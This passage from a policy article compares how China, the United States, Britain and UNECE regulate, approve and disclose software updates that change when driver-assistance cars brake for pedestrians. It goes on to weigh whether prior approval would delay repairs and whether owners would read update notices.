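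The change from 4 s to 2.5 s would need filing. It would also need approval if the braking point is one of the approved parameters, much as in Europe. Unlike in Europe, a Chinese maker cannot avoid notifying the authorities by deciding that the update is minor. However, a filing helps only if an official reads it closely, and the ministry would learn as little as an owner from a form that lists "optimised pedestrian response".

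China's mandatory national standard on software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new types of car since January 2026. It resembles Regulation 156 and requires that users be told the purpose of an update and which functions it changes. Users also have to confirm a wireless update before it installs, but an owner can confirm an update without knowing where the car will now brake. At the January 2026 meeting, China's representative said the country was also writing a national standard for driver assistance and was watching Regulation 171 closely as it did so.

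### The United States: notice follows a defect

In the United States, carmakers certify their own cars. Federal law sets safety standards and penalties for missing them, but no authority approves a car before sale or an update before release. A braking update could therefore go to every owner overnight, as long as the car still met the applicable standards.

US federal law does not generally require carmakers to tell owners what an update changes. A maker must notify owners when it or NHTSA finds a safety defect or a breach of a safety standard. The maker then has five working days to report the problem to NHTSA and normally 60 days to send owners a letter describing the defect, the risk and the remedy. NHTSA applies these rules to wireless repairs too. In October 2021, the agency asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that helped Autopilot detect the lights of emergency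 vehicles.

Under the rule, owners might not be told about an update that makes the car brake later for comfort, even though it leaves them less time to react. They would get a letter if the update made the car brake earlier to fix a safety defect. If NHTSA eventually decides that 2.5 s was too late, the recall letter could be the first official notice that the braking point had moved.

Since 2023, a more specific California law has required manufacturers to give owners a separate notice when an update adds a partial automation feature. The notice must name the feature and describe its functions and limits. The law does not apply to the braking update, which changes a feature without adding one.

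### Britain: rules for cars without a supervisor

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 concerns autonomous cars, and it counts a car as driving autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This excludes a test car with a safety driver and a Level 2 car with an attentive owner. For Level 2 systems, Britain relies on the UN rules, and its Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* gives guidance on Regulation 156.

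The government is drafting a statement of safety principles for authorising self-driving cars and monitoring them afterwards. The draft principles include anticipating hazards and behaving predictably around other road users, according to *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, a submission from the transport technology association ITS UK. The association supports the principles but wants clear definitions and objective measures.

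A requirement that cars behave predictably could cover the braking update even when nobody is supervising the car, because pedestrians also learn how a car behaves. Someone used to seeing it slow 44 m away may step back when it does not. But the requirement would be hard to enforce without a numerical threshold. Regulators could, for example, require a maker to report any update that moves the average braking point by more than 0.3 s.

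In June 2026 the UN body UNECE took a similar direction for self-driving cars, adopting a regulation that requires makers to give a reasoned case that their system is safe (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). If the case for a test car relies on a safety driver, an update that makes the car brake later weakens that case, and the maker should have to show that the driver can still intervene in time.

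### Whether approval would delay repairs

Makers argue that prior approval keeps drivers on faulty software for longer. Tesla replaced version 10.3 of its beta, which caused false emergency braking, within about two days. A month-long review would have delayed that fix.

The argument for speed is strong for repairs, but fast release also put version 10.3 in owners' cars. Regulators could let makers fix a fault or restore an earlier version at once and report it afterwards, while reviewing optional changes before release. Moving a braking point to give passengers a smoother ride can wait a month. Changes with a safety benefit of their own, such as braking later so that fewer cars get hit from behind, are harder to decide on because delaying them also delays that benefit. The maker should have to support its claim of a benefit with data.

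Separating repairs from other changes would also give makers a reason to call every change a repair. An authority would need to check some of these claims after release and penalise false ones, and it would need staff who can interpret the test data to do so.

### Whether anyone would read the notice

Manufacturers also argue that drivers don't read detailed notices, and they are at least partly right. Owners seldom consult the manual after an update, and they would probably miss the one important change in a list of 200. In Volvo's track experiments, some drivers waited for the car to act even after accurate training.

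Critics reply that drivers cannot supervise behaviour they have not been told about. Their case is strongest where the law makes the driver responsible for a Level 2 car at all times, as Regulation 171 does. Holding drivers responsible for noticing a fault is unreasonable if the maker withholds the information that distinguishes it from normal driving. A notice can also be useful even if few owners read it, because some owners retest each release and fleet managers brief their crews, and both need to know what has changed.

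A notice can protect the maker more than the driver. After a crash, the maker could point to the on-screen notice and argue that the driver had accepted the later braking. Even a well-written notice gives the driver no more time to react, so disclosure should not count as evidence that the new braking point is safe to supervise.

A useful notice could be short: "The car now slows later for people in the road. At 40 km/h, it starts slowing about 28 m away instead of 44 m." A maker could reserve such notices for changes above a fixed size, measured by replaying the same encounters through both versions. With a trained model, the figure would be an average, and the maker should label it as one.

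Under Regulation 171, the assistance is off at the start of each drive and the driver has to switch it on deliberately, so the car could use that moment to show drivers what an update changes. The first time after an update, the car could ask the driver where it will now start to slow and keep the feature off until the driver answers correctly. This would catch owners who had dismissed the update notice without reading it, but it would test only what they know, not whether they would act on it in time.
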